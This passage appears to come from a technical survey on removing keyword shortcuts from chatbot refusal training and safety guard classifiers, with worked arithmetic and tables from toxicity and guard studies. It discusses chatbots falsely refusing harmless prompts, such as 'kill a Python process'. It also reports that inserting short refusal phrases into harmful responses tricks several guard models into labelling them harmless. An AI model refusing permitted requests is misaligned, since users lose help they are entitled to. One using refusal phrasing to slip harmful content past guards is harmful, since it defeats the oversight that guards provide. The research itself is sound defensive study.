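| Cancer in a tissue sample | Color cast of the hospital's images | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 |
| Maturity of an ovarian follicle | Size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

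Last-layer retraining was weakest where the balanced set had only 32 images. The networks usually classified all of them correctly before retraining, since the images came from their own training data, so there was little loss left to learn from. The balanced set for the follicles had 372 images, and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, so it had more errors to learn from. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that separate data would probably have helped the method.

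Group DRO usually did better but was erratic. On the smiling task, its worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with correct group labels and 40.8% with labels from an automatic tool. Only 20% of the images that the tool placed in one of the rare groups belonged there, so its labels are unlikely to be the reason for the improvement. Delzer and Bender attribute such swings to model selection, because two validation images per rare group are too few to show which version of a model is better. Sagawa and colleagues had avoided this problem on Waterbirds by building a more balanced validation set, and warned that tuning on skewed data would be noisier.

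The best method overall, counterfactual knowledge distillation, creates new images for the rare groups instead of reweighting the existing ones. Both researchers helped develop it, and in this study it relied on a second model trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. The comparison is still a warning for refusal training, because group DRO cannot add variety to a group of only ten prompts. However, a pretrained language model may need fewer examples than these image networks, which started from random parameters.

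### Shifts inside a group

The guarantee for any mixture of groups assumes that the training examples in each group are typical of that group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, argue that this assumption often fails for small groups. Suppose again that most of the ten harmless toy prompts with a trigger were about programming. A model could have a low loss on all four groups in training and still refuse a question about killing weeds, because the content of one group had changed even though the mix of groups had not.

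Their method protects against two kinds of change at once. It allows any mixture of the groups, as group DRO does, and it also allows the examples within each group to move by up to a distance $\epsilon_g$. The model measures this distance between its own internal representations of the examples, taken just before the last layer, and an example keeps its label when it moves. Training then minimizes the loss on the worst combination of mixture and movement. The allowed distance is

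$$\epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}},$$

so small groups get more protection, by the same reasoning as the adjustment $C/\sqrt{n_g}$. In the toy dataset, harmless prompts with a trigger could move 6.7 times as far as harmful ones with a trigger. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the method reduces to ordinary group DRO.

Jo and colleagues chose this measure of distance because some common alternatives can only reweight examples already in the data. Reweighting prompts about programming, for example, cannot add prompts about gardening. To test the method, they re-split standard datasets so that the small groups changed between training and testing. They report that existing methods failed on these tests while theirs remained robust.

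The distance $\epsilon$ would be hard to choose in refusal training. XSTest's matched prompts, such as "kill a Python process" and "kill a person", may lie close together in a model's representation. If $\epsilon$ is too large, training could treat requests for help with violence as harmless. If it is too small, the region around harmless programming prompts may not include harmless gardening prompts.

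### What the method needs

Group DRO requires a group label on every training example. In refusal training, the target response already shows whether the developer considers a prompt harmful, so the only label to add is whether the prompt contains a trigger. These labels may not have to be exact. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender, the true shortcut in CelebA, with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, making 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with exact labels and 37.8% with ordinary training. A rough list of triggers might be enough, although results on image attributes are only weak evidence about prompts.

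The data must also contain examples from every group. If the toy dataset contained no harmless prompts with a trigger, the maximum would cover only the other three groups, and refusing every prompt with a trigger would not increase it.

Finally, the losses must be comparable across groups, and in a model that writes text they usually are not. A refusal is short and formulaic, while a helpful answer can take many forms, so even an excellent model gives each word of an answer a lower probability. Suppose the lowest achievable loss per token is 0.8 on answers and 0.05 on refusals. With a step size of 1, ten updates at those losses would make the weight of a group of harmless requests about 1,800 times that of a group of harmful ones. The loss on refusals could rise to 0.8 without increasing the worst-group loss. At that level, the model gives a typical refusal token a probability of only 45%.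 If the first token of a refusal were that uncertain, the model could comply with up to 55% of harmful requests while the worst-group loss stayed the same.

Summing the loss over tokens instead of averaging it would make the imbalance worse, because answers are longer than refusals. To correct this, a developer could subtract from each group's loss the lowest value that a well-trained model reaches on that group, or compute the loss only on the decision to refuse or answer. Group-robust DPO, the version of the method for preference data, also compares losses across groups, so it also needs them to be comparable. A group with many mislabeled prompts keeps a high loss however good the model is, and group DRO then gives those wrong labels the most weight.

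## What these methods did for toxicity classifiers and safety guards

Toxicity detection is the closest precedent for refusal training among the tasks on which researchers have tried these methods. A toxicity classifier also makes a yes-or-no decision about a text and can also learn to react to a word instead of the meaning. Its triggers include names of identity groups, swear words and features of dialect. Because it outputs only a label, there is no need to compare the loss on a short refusal with the loss on a long answer.

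### Adding harmless examples

Researchers at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, found that their toxicity classifier gave an unreasonably high score to the sentence "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the training data had the same proportion, about 58% of the comments containing the word were toxic, which made it about as strong a cue as negation is in SNLI.

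The researchers responded by adding passages from Wikipedia articles, choosing passages that contained the overrepresented identity terms. For each term, they added enough that the share of toxic texts among those with the term matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length. In total they added 4,620 passages, an increase of less than 4%. Nobody labeled the passages individually, but 99.5% of the 1,000 examples the researchers checked were non-toxic.

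To test the result, they filled templates such as "I hate all ..." and "I am a ... person, ask me anything" with different identity terms, which gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They trained each version of the model ten times. A control version used 4,620 randomly chosen article passages instead of the selected ones.

| Training data | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, template sentences | False positive gaps | False negative gaps |
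|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 | 36.73 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 | 36.91 |
| With passages containing identity terms | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 | 30.73 |

AUC is the probability that a model gives a random toxic text a higher score than a random non-toxic one. The false positive gap for an identity term is the difference between the error rate on non-toxic sentences with that term and the rate on all non-toxic sentences. The selected passages reduced the sum of these gaps over all the terms by 29%, while the random passages did not reduce it, so the benefit came from what the passages contained. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed.

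The list had only 51 terms, and no single gap can exceed 1, so the total of 74 is probably the sum over all ten training runs. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10, and much of the bias remained, even on simple sentences with terms the researchers had chosen themselves.

The same recipe would only partly fix the toy dataset of prompts. Adding 440 harmless prompts with the trigger would make half of the prompts with the trigger harmful, the same share as in the original dataset overall. But only 9.3% of the prompts without the trigger would be harmful, so the trigger would still help to predict the label. Dixon and colleagues did not have this problem because any one identity term appears in few toxic comments. When most harmful examples contain the trigger, a developer must also add harmful examples without it.

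### Scores on CivilComments

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) released a large set of real online comments in which crowd workers had marked references to identity groups. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that test models on data unlike their training data, includes a version of this dataset, called CivilComments-WILDS, that measures worst-group accuracy.

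The benchmark has about 450,000 comments, and at least ten crowd workers judged the toxicity of each one. It has 16 groups, made up of the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White). The groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities, and comments that mention none belong to no group.

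A presentation of *Just Train Twice* reports that a classifier trained in the ordinary way (ERM) is 92.6% accurate on average but 69.2% accurate on non-toxic comments that mention Black people, which means it would wrongly flag about three in ten of these comments. The presentation credits the second figure to the WILDS researchers, but *WILDS* reports 69.2% as the worst-group accuracy of a different model, trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, so the two figures should be compared with caution.

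In *WILDS*, the ordinary model did worse on toxic comments mentioning other religions than on this group, classifying only 57.4% of them correctly. Toxic comments are a minority of the data, and the model missed many of them whichever identity they mentioned. It therefore flagged harmless comments about some groups and missed abuse against others.

The table gives test accuracies in percent. The first five rows come from *WILDS*, which fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The last five rows come from *Just Train Twice*.

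| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Equal sampling of toxic and non-toxic comments | 89.8 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO on toxic and non-toxic comments | 90.2 | 69.1 |
| Equal sampling, also split by mention of Black people | 89.2 | 66.2 |
| Group DRO, also split by mention of Black people | 89.9 | 70.0 |
| Ordinary | 92.6 | 59.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 92.5 | 60.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 92.5 | 58.8 |
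| Just Train Twice | 91.1 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 69.9 |

In toxicity classification, Just Train Twice closed 94% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, about twice as much as on MultiNLI. Its first model found the exceptions more reliably than on MultiNLI, misclassifying 96.9% of the worst group. That group made up 0.9% of the training data and 7.8% of the first model's errors.

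Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally, which uses no information about identities, did as well as any more elaborate method, to within the variation between training runs. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from correcting the shortage of toxic comments. The scores are weak evidence of whether any method stopped the classifier from treating the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity.

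The per-group results suggest that the model still relied on the shortcut. With group DRO on the two labels, accuracy on non-toxic comments was 92.6% for those mentioning Christians, 76.0% for LGBTQ people, 73.4% for White people and 72.2% for Black people. The model flagged harmless comments about Black people almost four times as often as harmless comments about Christians. On toxic comments, accuracy was higher for those mentioning Black people (79.6%) than for those mentioning Christians (69.2%). A model that treats any mention of race as evidence of toxicity would produce this pattern.

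The WILDS researchers then gave comments mentioning Black people their own groups. Accuracy on those comments improved slightly, but it fell on some other groups, including non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. Similarly, a developer who protects one trigger in refusal training could see accuracy fall on another. Using all 16 groups at once would require a further change to the methods, which assume that each example belongs to exactly one group.

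The problem persists in recent work. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) also reports its lowest accuracy on non-toxic comments mentioning Black people, at 44.0%. It divides the comments differently, using 24 identity annotations, so the figure isn't comparable with those in the table.

### When the labels are wrong

These methods all treat the labels as correct and change only how much the model learns from each example. But *WILDS* suggests that crowd workers may disagree more about comments that mention some groups than others, which could explain part of the remaining gap. The researchers could not test this by training a model on one group alone, because comments mentioning Black people make up less than 4% of the training data.

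Dialect makes the problem more serious. Toxicity detectors have flagged friendly greetings that contain markers of African American English. A crowd worker who does not know the dialect may make the same mistake, and the classifier then learns it from the label. In such a case, the training data has too few examples of harmless speech in the dialect and also labels some of that speech as toxic.

Suppose that a dataset with such labels contains 100 friendly greetings in the dialect, that crowd workers marked 60 as toxic, and that nothing in the text distinguishes those 60 from the rest. A shortcut-only model that uses only the dialect gives "toxic" a probability of 60%. Debiasing by reweighting with this model gives the two labels equal total weight, as it did in the toy dataset. The main model then minimizes its training loss by giving each greeting a 50% probability of being toxic, although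 the correct probability is zero.

Debiasing would also give 50% if crowd workers had mislabeled only ten greetings. Ordinary training would then give 10%, which is much closer to the truth. Debiasing can therefore make a classifier worse when the rare label is an error rather than a real exception.

The other methods have no better information. A product of experts also ends at 50%. Learned-mixin, the ensemble in which the main model sets the weight of the shortcut-only model, can move the figure up or down, but the labels do not show which direction is right. Data filtering removes the examples that a simple model classifies easily. Here it would remove the 60 mislabeled greetings, but also genuinely abusive comments written in the dialect. Relabeling the 60 greetings fixes the error directly, and the dialect then no longer predicts toxicity in this set.

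*WILDS* describes a similar failure in data on people whom the New York City police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Models that predicted whether the person had a weapon did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians. These two groups made up more than 90% of the stops, so a shortage of examples could not explain this. Training only on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the disparities. The researchers concluded that the data was probably noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

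In refusal data, a wrong label would be a written refusal of a harmless request. If whoever wrote the toy dataset's responses had refused all ten harmless prompts with a trigger, the 460 prompts with the trigger would contain no exceptions to the trigger rule, and none of the methods could correct it. Someone would have to reread the ten prompts and write answers.

### Keywords in guard models

A guard model screens a chatbot's inputs or outputs by labeling them harmful or harmless, which makes it the current system most like a toxicity classifier. When a guard wrongly flags a harmless prompt, the user may get a refusal even if the chatbot would have answered.

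Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* that current guards often rely too heavily on keywords that happened to go with one label in training. The guards' performance fell significantly when the distribution of keywords changed. The researchers also studied ways to reduce this reliance and concluded that reducing it was not enough, because a guard must also learn to use the features that determine harm. In the toy dataset, for example, a model that has learned only the trigger can only guess when the trigger is absent.

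They measured the effect of keywords by adding words associated with one label to prompts. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) object in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that the added words can change a prompt's meaning or provide real evidence for the label. A guard may then be right to react to them.

### Refusals as a shortcut for guards

Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by studying a different cue, whether a chatbot's response sounds like a refusal. Some guards judge these responses as well as users' prompts. A response that sounds like a refusal is usually harmless, but it can contain harmful content if the chatbot declines in one sentence and complies in the next. The researchers counted how often this happens in responses to harmful prompts in two widely used training sets for guards.

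| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| No refusal, unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| No refusal, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals have the label "unharmful". These labels may all be correct, unlike those of the greetings in the dialect example, but a guard trained on them can learn to treat any response with refusal language as unharmful. Reweighting can't correct this because the dataset has no harmful refusals to upweight. GR-Train has 114 harmful refusals and 19,636 unharmful ones, so giving the two groups equal total weight would make each harmful refusal count 172 times as much as each unharmful one.

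To find out whether guards had learned the shortcut, the researchers added a short refusal phrase to each of a set of harmful responses, so the right verdict was still "harmful". As a control, they added sentences that did not express a refusal. The table gives the percentage of 282 harmful responses for which at least one of three added phrases changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful.

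| Guard | Training data | Refusal phrases | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | undisclosed | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | undisclosed | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | undisclosed | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | undisclosed | 6.0 | 3.9 |
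| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The percentages understate the effect on WildGuard because it recognized only 67.4% of the harmful responses before the researchers changed them. The refusal phrases reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. Smaller guards were usually more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family, by about seven percentage points on average.

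The two guards trained on Aegis2 data reacted barely more to refusal phrases than to control sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added synthetic safe responses, many of which do something other than refuse, such as explaining a danger, offering another kind of help or changing the subject. In WildGuardMix, by contrast, 82% of the unharmful responses to harmful prompts are refusals. A guard trained on many kinds of safe response cannot identify them all by refusal language, so training should push it to rely more on content.

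This is good evidence that varied data helps, but it does not isolate the cause, because the guards also differ in other ways and Feng and colleagues did not train the same guard with and without the extra responses. On unmodified responses, the Aegis2 guards were less accurate than WildGuard and the larger GuardReasoner. Their F1 scores for harmful content were 74.0 and 73.4, compared with 75.9 for WildGuard and 79.3 for GuardReasoner.

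The researchers also tried to remove the shortcut without retraining the guards. They searched each guard for the attention heads and single neurons that produced the wrong verdicts, using up to 300 examples in which a refusal phrase had changed the verdict and 150 ordinary examples whose verdicts had to stay the same. They then switched off these components, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total. Across the seven guards not trained on Aegis2 data, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while the average F1 score for harmful content barely changed (75.3 to 75.0).

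The method worked less well on GuardReasoner, where the smaller version still failed on 11.7% of the responses. A less careful application, which could switch off only neurons, cut WildGuard's failure rate to zero but also lowered the share of harmful responses it recognized from 67.4% to 30.1%. Refusal phrases no longer misled that guard, partly because it had stopped recognizing most harmful content. This fits Tasawong and colleagues' conclusion that removing a shortcut does not teach a model the task.

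A guard's mistakes can also spread to other models. If a developer uses a guard to sort a chatbot's training examples, harmless prompts that the guard flags because of a keyword may receive refusals as their target responses. The chatbot would then learn the guard's shortcut from these wrong labels, which debiasing the chatbot could not correct.

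## Building a shortcut-only model and group labels for refusal

To use these methods in refusal training, a developer first needs a shortcut-only model for ensembles and confidence regularization, or a group label on every example for group DRO. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* distinguishes two ways to build a shortcut-only model. Researchers either give the model only the shortcut as input, or limit its size or training data so that it learns the shortcut by itself.

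### Candidates for the shortcut-only model

XSTest's matched prompts, such as "kill a Python process" and "kill a person", provide a simple test for a shortcut-only model of refusal. A model that can use only the trigger must give both prompts the same label, so it gets exactly half of such prompts right. A score well above 50% means the model also uses the rest of the prompt and is too strong to serve as a shortcut-only model.

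A bag-of-words classifier learns how strongly each word in a prompt predicts a refusal. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained similar classifiers on counts of single words and word pairs to detect malicious prompts. Their accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% across combinations of datasets and was mostly above 95%. Vocabulary therefore predicts the label for most prompts, but a classifier this accurate is probably too strong to serve as a shortcut-only model. It can learn that "person" suggests harm and "Python" does not, so it could classify the XSTest pair correctly without using the rest of the prompt. The developer could limit its vocabulary to suspected triggers, but it would still miss cues that depend on longer phrases.

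Training the same kind of classifier on a chatbot's actual refusals can also help find triggers that people might leave off a hand-written list. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) used logistic regression to predict which prompts ChatGPT would refuse. On 10,000 questions from Quora, the strongest predictors included "trump", "stupid" and plural names of groups, such as "girls", "indians" and "muslims".

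A very small language model reads the whole prompt in order, so it can pick up cues that nobody has named. The 4-million-parameter model that Sanh and colleagues used classified 99.8% of the entailed pairs in HANS correctly and 0.4% of the others, which is almost pure reliance on word overlap. When they used a 41-million-parameter model instead, the main model made the opposite error, scoring 97% on the non-entailed pairs and 3% on the entailed ones. It scored 28% on MultiNLI, which is worse than guessing. The larger model already got most examples right, so the main model learned mostly from the few that the larger model confidently got wrong. The equivalent refusal model would answer nearly every harmful request that contains a trigger. A very small model also misses shortcuts that take some knowledge to notice, such as a link between drug slang and refusals.

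An early checkpoint, a copy of the main model saved near the start of safety training, has the knowledge that a small model lacks. Utama and colleagues used briefly trained copies, which captured several shortcuts at once. But in refusal training, the copy starts from a model that has already read about Python processes, so it may tell "kill a Python process" from "kill a person" within a few steps. The developer would have to run the paired test on several checkpoints to find one that still fails it.

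The last candidate is a large model that receives only the trigger words from each prompt. It gives both prompts in a matched pair the same prediction, so it scores exactly 50% on the paired test. It can also use the words' meanings, so it could handle a trigger that is rare in the training data. However, it misses every shortcut that isn't on the trigger list, including style and format. It becomes too strong if several triggers together reveal the request, as "build", "bomb" and "airport" would. To check for this, the developer can compare its accuracy given all the triggers in a prompt with its accuracy given only one.

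### DeShortcut-Align

Two of these candidates require a list of triggers, and so do group labels. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gets a list by having a language model strip the explicitly harmful words from harmful prompts and keep what remains. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much a refusal depends on each word in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

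They start with a harmful prompt $x$ that the model refuses, and keep the reasoning $r$ and the refusal $y$ that it wrote. They then replace one prompt token at a time with a neutral mask and measure how much the likelihood of the same refusal changes:

$$S(x_i) = \left|\, \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{t \in A} \Big( \log P_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x}^{(i)}, r, y_{<t}) - \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, r, y_{<t}) \Big) \right|.$$

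Here $A$ is the set of tokens in the refusal and $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$ is the prompt with token $i$ masked. If masking a prompt token lowers the average log-probability of the refusal's tokens from $-0.1$ to $-0.9$, the score is 0.8, and the typical probability of a refusal token falls from 90% to 41%. A prompt of $L$ tokens takes $L+1$ passes through the model, one for the original and one for each masked version. The researchers average the score over three prompt formats, so a prompt of 40 tokens takes 123 passes. The model generates no new text, which keeps the compute low.

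Next, they take the 15 highest-scoring tokens in each harmful prompt, or half of the prompt's tokens if that is fewer. They have GPT-4o write a harmless prompt that contains all of these tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 write a helpful answer to it. One harmful prompt asked the model to play a financier and reveal insider information. Its high-scoring tokens included "unpublished", "sophisticated" and "reveal", and GPT-4o used them in a request about presenting unpublished research on markets at an academic conference.

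The researchers also describe three phases in ordinary safety training with reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for each good response. In the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly and the model came to depend on the chat template, the fixed text around each prompt. From step 40 to step 100, this dependence shrank but false refusals kept rising, which they interpret as a switch to relying on sensitive words. After step 100, the reward was close to its maximum and little signal was left to correct the model, as the theory of gradient starvation would predict. If they are right, a checkpoint from before step 40 would mainly capture dependence on the template, not on sensitive words. The evidence for the switch is indirect, though, because a model that was becoming more cautious overall would also refuse more harmless prompts.

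The table compares the full method, which also trains the model to ignore the template, with ordinary safety training. False refusals are the percentage of responses that fell short of full compliance, averaged over three test sets, including XSTest. The last two columns give the percentage of harmful prompts the model did not comply with, averaged over three other test sets.

| Model and training | False refusals, ordinary | False refusals, DeShortcut-Align | Harmful prompts resisted, ordinary | Harmful prompts resisted, DeShortcut-Align |
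|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, SFT | 48.7 | 33.7 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, reinforcement learning | 74.3 | 31.0 | 99.9 | 97.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, SFT | 45.0 | 22.7 | 95.4 | 88.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, reinforcement learning | 42.3 | 20.3 | 99.5 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 43.0 | 27.7 | 94.8 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 34.0 | 18.7 | 99.6 | 98.3 |

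False refusals fell in every row, but so did resistance to harmful prompts. With SFT, unsafe compliance more than doubled on the 14B model (from 4.6% to 11.4%) and on Qwen3-4B. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B did better. Over three training runs, its false refusals fell from 34.1% to 27.9% and its resistance stayed at about 85%. On the 7B model, *DeShortcut-Align* also reports results for STAR-1, an existing safety dataset that supplied the harmful prompts for its SFT. A model trained on STAR-1 had 35.0% false refusals and resisted 90.7% of harmful prompts, arguably a better balance than the new method achieved with SFT.

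Nearly all of the drop in false refusals came from the added harmless prompts. With reinforcement learning on the 7B model, those prompts alone lowered false refusals to 28.7%, while the template training alone left them at 70.0%. To test whether the masking score mattered, Liu and colleagues also built harmless prompts around tokens chosen in other ways. They ran this comparison on the 7B model with SFT and without the template training.

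| Tokens kept in the harmless prompts | False refusals | Harmful prompts resisted |
|---|---|---|
| No harmless prompts added | 48.7 | 90.2 |
| Random | 35.3 | 80.2 |
| Highest gradient | 34.3 | 80.1 |
| Most attention | 32.7 | 85.3 |
| Highest masking score | 28.0 | 85.9 |

Prompts built around random tokens achieved about two thirds of the reduction in false refusals. Much of the benefit therefore came from adding harmless prompts of any sort, presumably because they made the model less cautious in general. The masking score helped mostly by limiting the loss of safety, and there it was only slightly better than attention.

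The most direct evidence for a word shortcut is a test that paired 150 harmful prompts with generated harmless counterparts. The model with ordinary reinforcement learning resisted 98.7% of the harmful prompts and refused 94.7% of the harmless ones. With DeShortcut-Align, the model resisted 98.0% of the harmful prompts and refused 32.7% of the harmless ones. The harmless test and training prompts came from the same procedure, which favors the method. All the harmless test prompts also contained sensitive words, so the test can't distinguish a model that reacts to the words from one that refuses almost everything.

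### Turning scores into groups

The target responses already show whether a prompt is harmful or harmless, which is half of its group label. The masking scores can help with the other half, whether the prompt contains a trigger, but they need some work first. Because they are absolute values, a word that makes a refusal less likely can rank as high as one that makes it more likely. They also apply to tokens, which are often pieces of words. In the insider trading example, the list contained "falls", from "windfalls", and GPT-4o met the requirement by writing about "economic falls", so the new prompt did not contain "windfalls".

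The scores also can't separate a trigger from real evidence of harm. Liu and colleagues compute them only on harmful prompts, and masking "bomb" in a request for bomb-making instructions ought to make a refusal less likely. A developer could build the labels in four steps:

1. Compute the scores with their signs, and join the pieces of each word.
2. Keep the words that make refusal more likely in many different harmful prompts.
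3. Test each of these words in harmless prompts, for example by replacing "kill" with "stop" in "how do I kill a Python process?" If the model refuses the original more often, the word is a trigger.
4. Mark each training prompt by whether it contains a trigger, and combine the mark with the harmful or harmless label.

A shortcut-only model can help find the exceptions without a word list. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) selects the training examples on which such a model is confident and wrong. In the toy dataset, the model gives the wrong decision a probability of 97.8% on the ten harmless prompts with a trigger and 90.7% on the 50 harmful prompts without one. A 95% threshold would select only the ten harmless prompts, and a 90% threshold would select all 60.

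### Harmful prompts in the harmless group

A missed trigger does limited damage, since the prompt joins the 490 harmless ones without a trigger and gets less weight than it should. A wrong harm label can do much more. In the earlier toy example, annotators mark five harmful prompts with a trigger as harmless and answer them helpfully. The annotators' error rate is only 1.1%, but those five prompts make up a third of the 15 in the "harmless, with trigger" group.

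With ordinary training, a main model that can recognize a harmful request but cannot tell these five from the other 445 would learn to comply with 5 in 450 such requests, or 1.1%. Reweighting with the shortcut-only model gives each of the 445 refusals a weight of 15/460 and each of the five harmful answers a weight of 445/460. The totals are 14.5 and 4.8, so the model would minimize its loss by complying with 25% of the harmful prompts that contain a trigger. A product of experts leads to the same 25%. Under group DRO, the model would comply with about 32%, because group DRO trades some loss on the correct refusals for a lower loss on the group with the five errors.

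In general, if $N$ prompts with a trigger have the label "harmless" and $m$ of them are really harmful, reweighting teaches the model to comply with a share of

$$\frac{m}{N+m}$$

of the harmful prompts with a trigger. The number of correctly labeled harmful prompts does not appear in the formula, so collecting more of them does not help. Harmless prompts written for the purpose are safer, because no errors leak in from the much larger harmful group. A human expert judged 98.7% of the generated prompts in *DeShortcut-Align* to be harmless. At that rate, about eight of the 627 prompts that the researchers added for SFT would be harmful, and reweighting would raise unsafe compliance by little more than one percentage point.

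### A trigger is also evidence

The main obstacle to using these methods is that a word that triggers false refusals can also be legitimate evidence for refusing. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) calls a feature necessary if changing it would change the label, and sufficient if its presence determines the label in any context. A watermark on a photograph is neither. The word "kill" in "how do I kill a person?" is necessary, because replacing it with "call" changes the right response, but it is not sufficient. The word "muslims" in a question is usually neither, so a developer might reasonably want to remove all its influence on refusals, but removing the influence of "kill" would make the model worse.

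*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) points out that a feature can be uninformative about the label on its own even though the label depends on it. If half of the training prompts with "kill" are harmful, the word alone does not predict harm, but "kill" together with "person" still does. Balancing or reweighting the data therefore still lets a model use the word in combination with its object. Training the model to respond the same way with or without the word would prevent that.

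Balancing makes a model underestimate the chance that a prompt containing a trigger is harmful when the rest of the prompt is unclear. Suppose everything except the trigger makes a prompt 20% likely to be harmful. In the toy dataset, the trigger is 45 times as common in harmful prompts as in harmless ones, which would raise the figure to 92%. For the programming assistant described in the discussion of group DRO, 80% of harmful prompts and 53% of harmless ones contain a trigger, so the right figure is a little over 27%. A model that gives the trigger no weight stays at 20%. In a general chatbot, where violent verbs are less often technical terms, the right figure would be higher than for the programming assistant. This arithmetic assumes, as the derivation behind product of experts does, that the trigger is independent of the rest of the prompt given the label, which is doubtful in refusal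 data.

Product of experts, the basic reweighting rule and confidence regularization all aim to make the trigger useless on its own. A developer can weaken the correction by raising the shortcut-only model's probabilities to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 before combining them with the main model's. In the toy dataset, the trigger would then still multiply the main model's odds of refusing by $45^{1-\alpha}$, which is about 2.1 at $\alpha = 0.8$. The annealing method of Utama and colleagues ends training at $\alpha = 0.8$. The right $\alpha$ is hard to choose because it depends on how people will use the chatbot.

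Adding the ordinary loss to the ensemble loss is another way to keep part of the cue. Sanh and colleagues found that this reduced the gain on HANS but helped on reading comprehension. On questions with misleading sentences added to the passage, BERT scored 54.0 with ordinary training, 54.9 with product of experts and 56.8 with both losses. On ordinary questions, the scores were 88.7, 83.1 and 86.5. Sanh and colleagues suspect that the small model had learned something useful for this task, and that removing all of it was a mistake. Trigger words probably also carry some useful information for deciding when to refuse.

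Learned-mixin can in principle rely on the trigger more for some prompts than for others, but the strength of its entropy penalty is hard to set. Group DRO is the most tolerant because it lets the model keep using the trigger word as long as no group does worse as a result. The five wrong labels also damaged it more than any other method, so its tolerance is useful only if the labels are clean.

### Checks before training

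The developer should measure the shortcut-only model's accuracy on held-out prompts separately for each group, because overall accuracy hides differences between groups.

| Group | Shortcut captured | Model too strong | Model too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger | near 100% | near 100% | about 50% |
| Harmful, without trigger | near 0% | high | about 50% |
| Harmless, with trigger | near 0% | high | about 50% |
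| Harmless, without trigger | near 100% | near 100% | about 50% |

Ten harmless prompts with a trigger are too few to test a shortcut-only model. Even if the model gets all ten wrong, it could still be right on up to about a quarter of such prompts. A few hundred extra test prompts, written in matched pairs, would give a much firmer answer.

People should also read every prompt in the rare groups and judge it without seeing its label. In the toy dataset with five wrong labels, reading the 15 prompts that contain a trigger and are labeled harmless would reveal all five errors, whereas 15 prompts drawn at random from the whole dataset would usually contain none. A language model is a weaker check, particularly on its own work. GPT-4o judged all the generated prompts in *DeShortcut-Align* harmless, but the human expert did not judge all of them harmless.

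Reviewers should also look at the style of the prompts. GPT-4o's instructions suggested settings such as academic study, fiction and cybersecurity defense, and people use the same settings to disguise harmful requests. A model could learn to treat an academic tone as a reason to answer. The results are mixed. In SFT on the 7B model, resistance to WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful prompts, fell from 84.8% to 76.0%, a larger drop than on either of the other two safety sets. However, the same model's average resistance to three automated attacks rose from 82.7% to 91.7%.

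## Applying the ensemble to a model that generates text

A classifier makes one prediction per input, so a product of experts only has to multiply that prediction's probabilities by the shortcut-only model's. A chatbot's response can have hundreds of tokens, each with its own probability and its own term in the training loss. A developer therefore has to choose whether to apply the shortcut-only model to the decision to refuse, to every token of the response, or to the output of a separate model that scores whole responses.

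### The first few tokens settle most refusals

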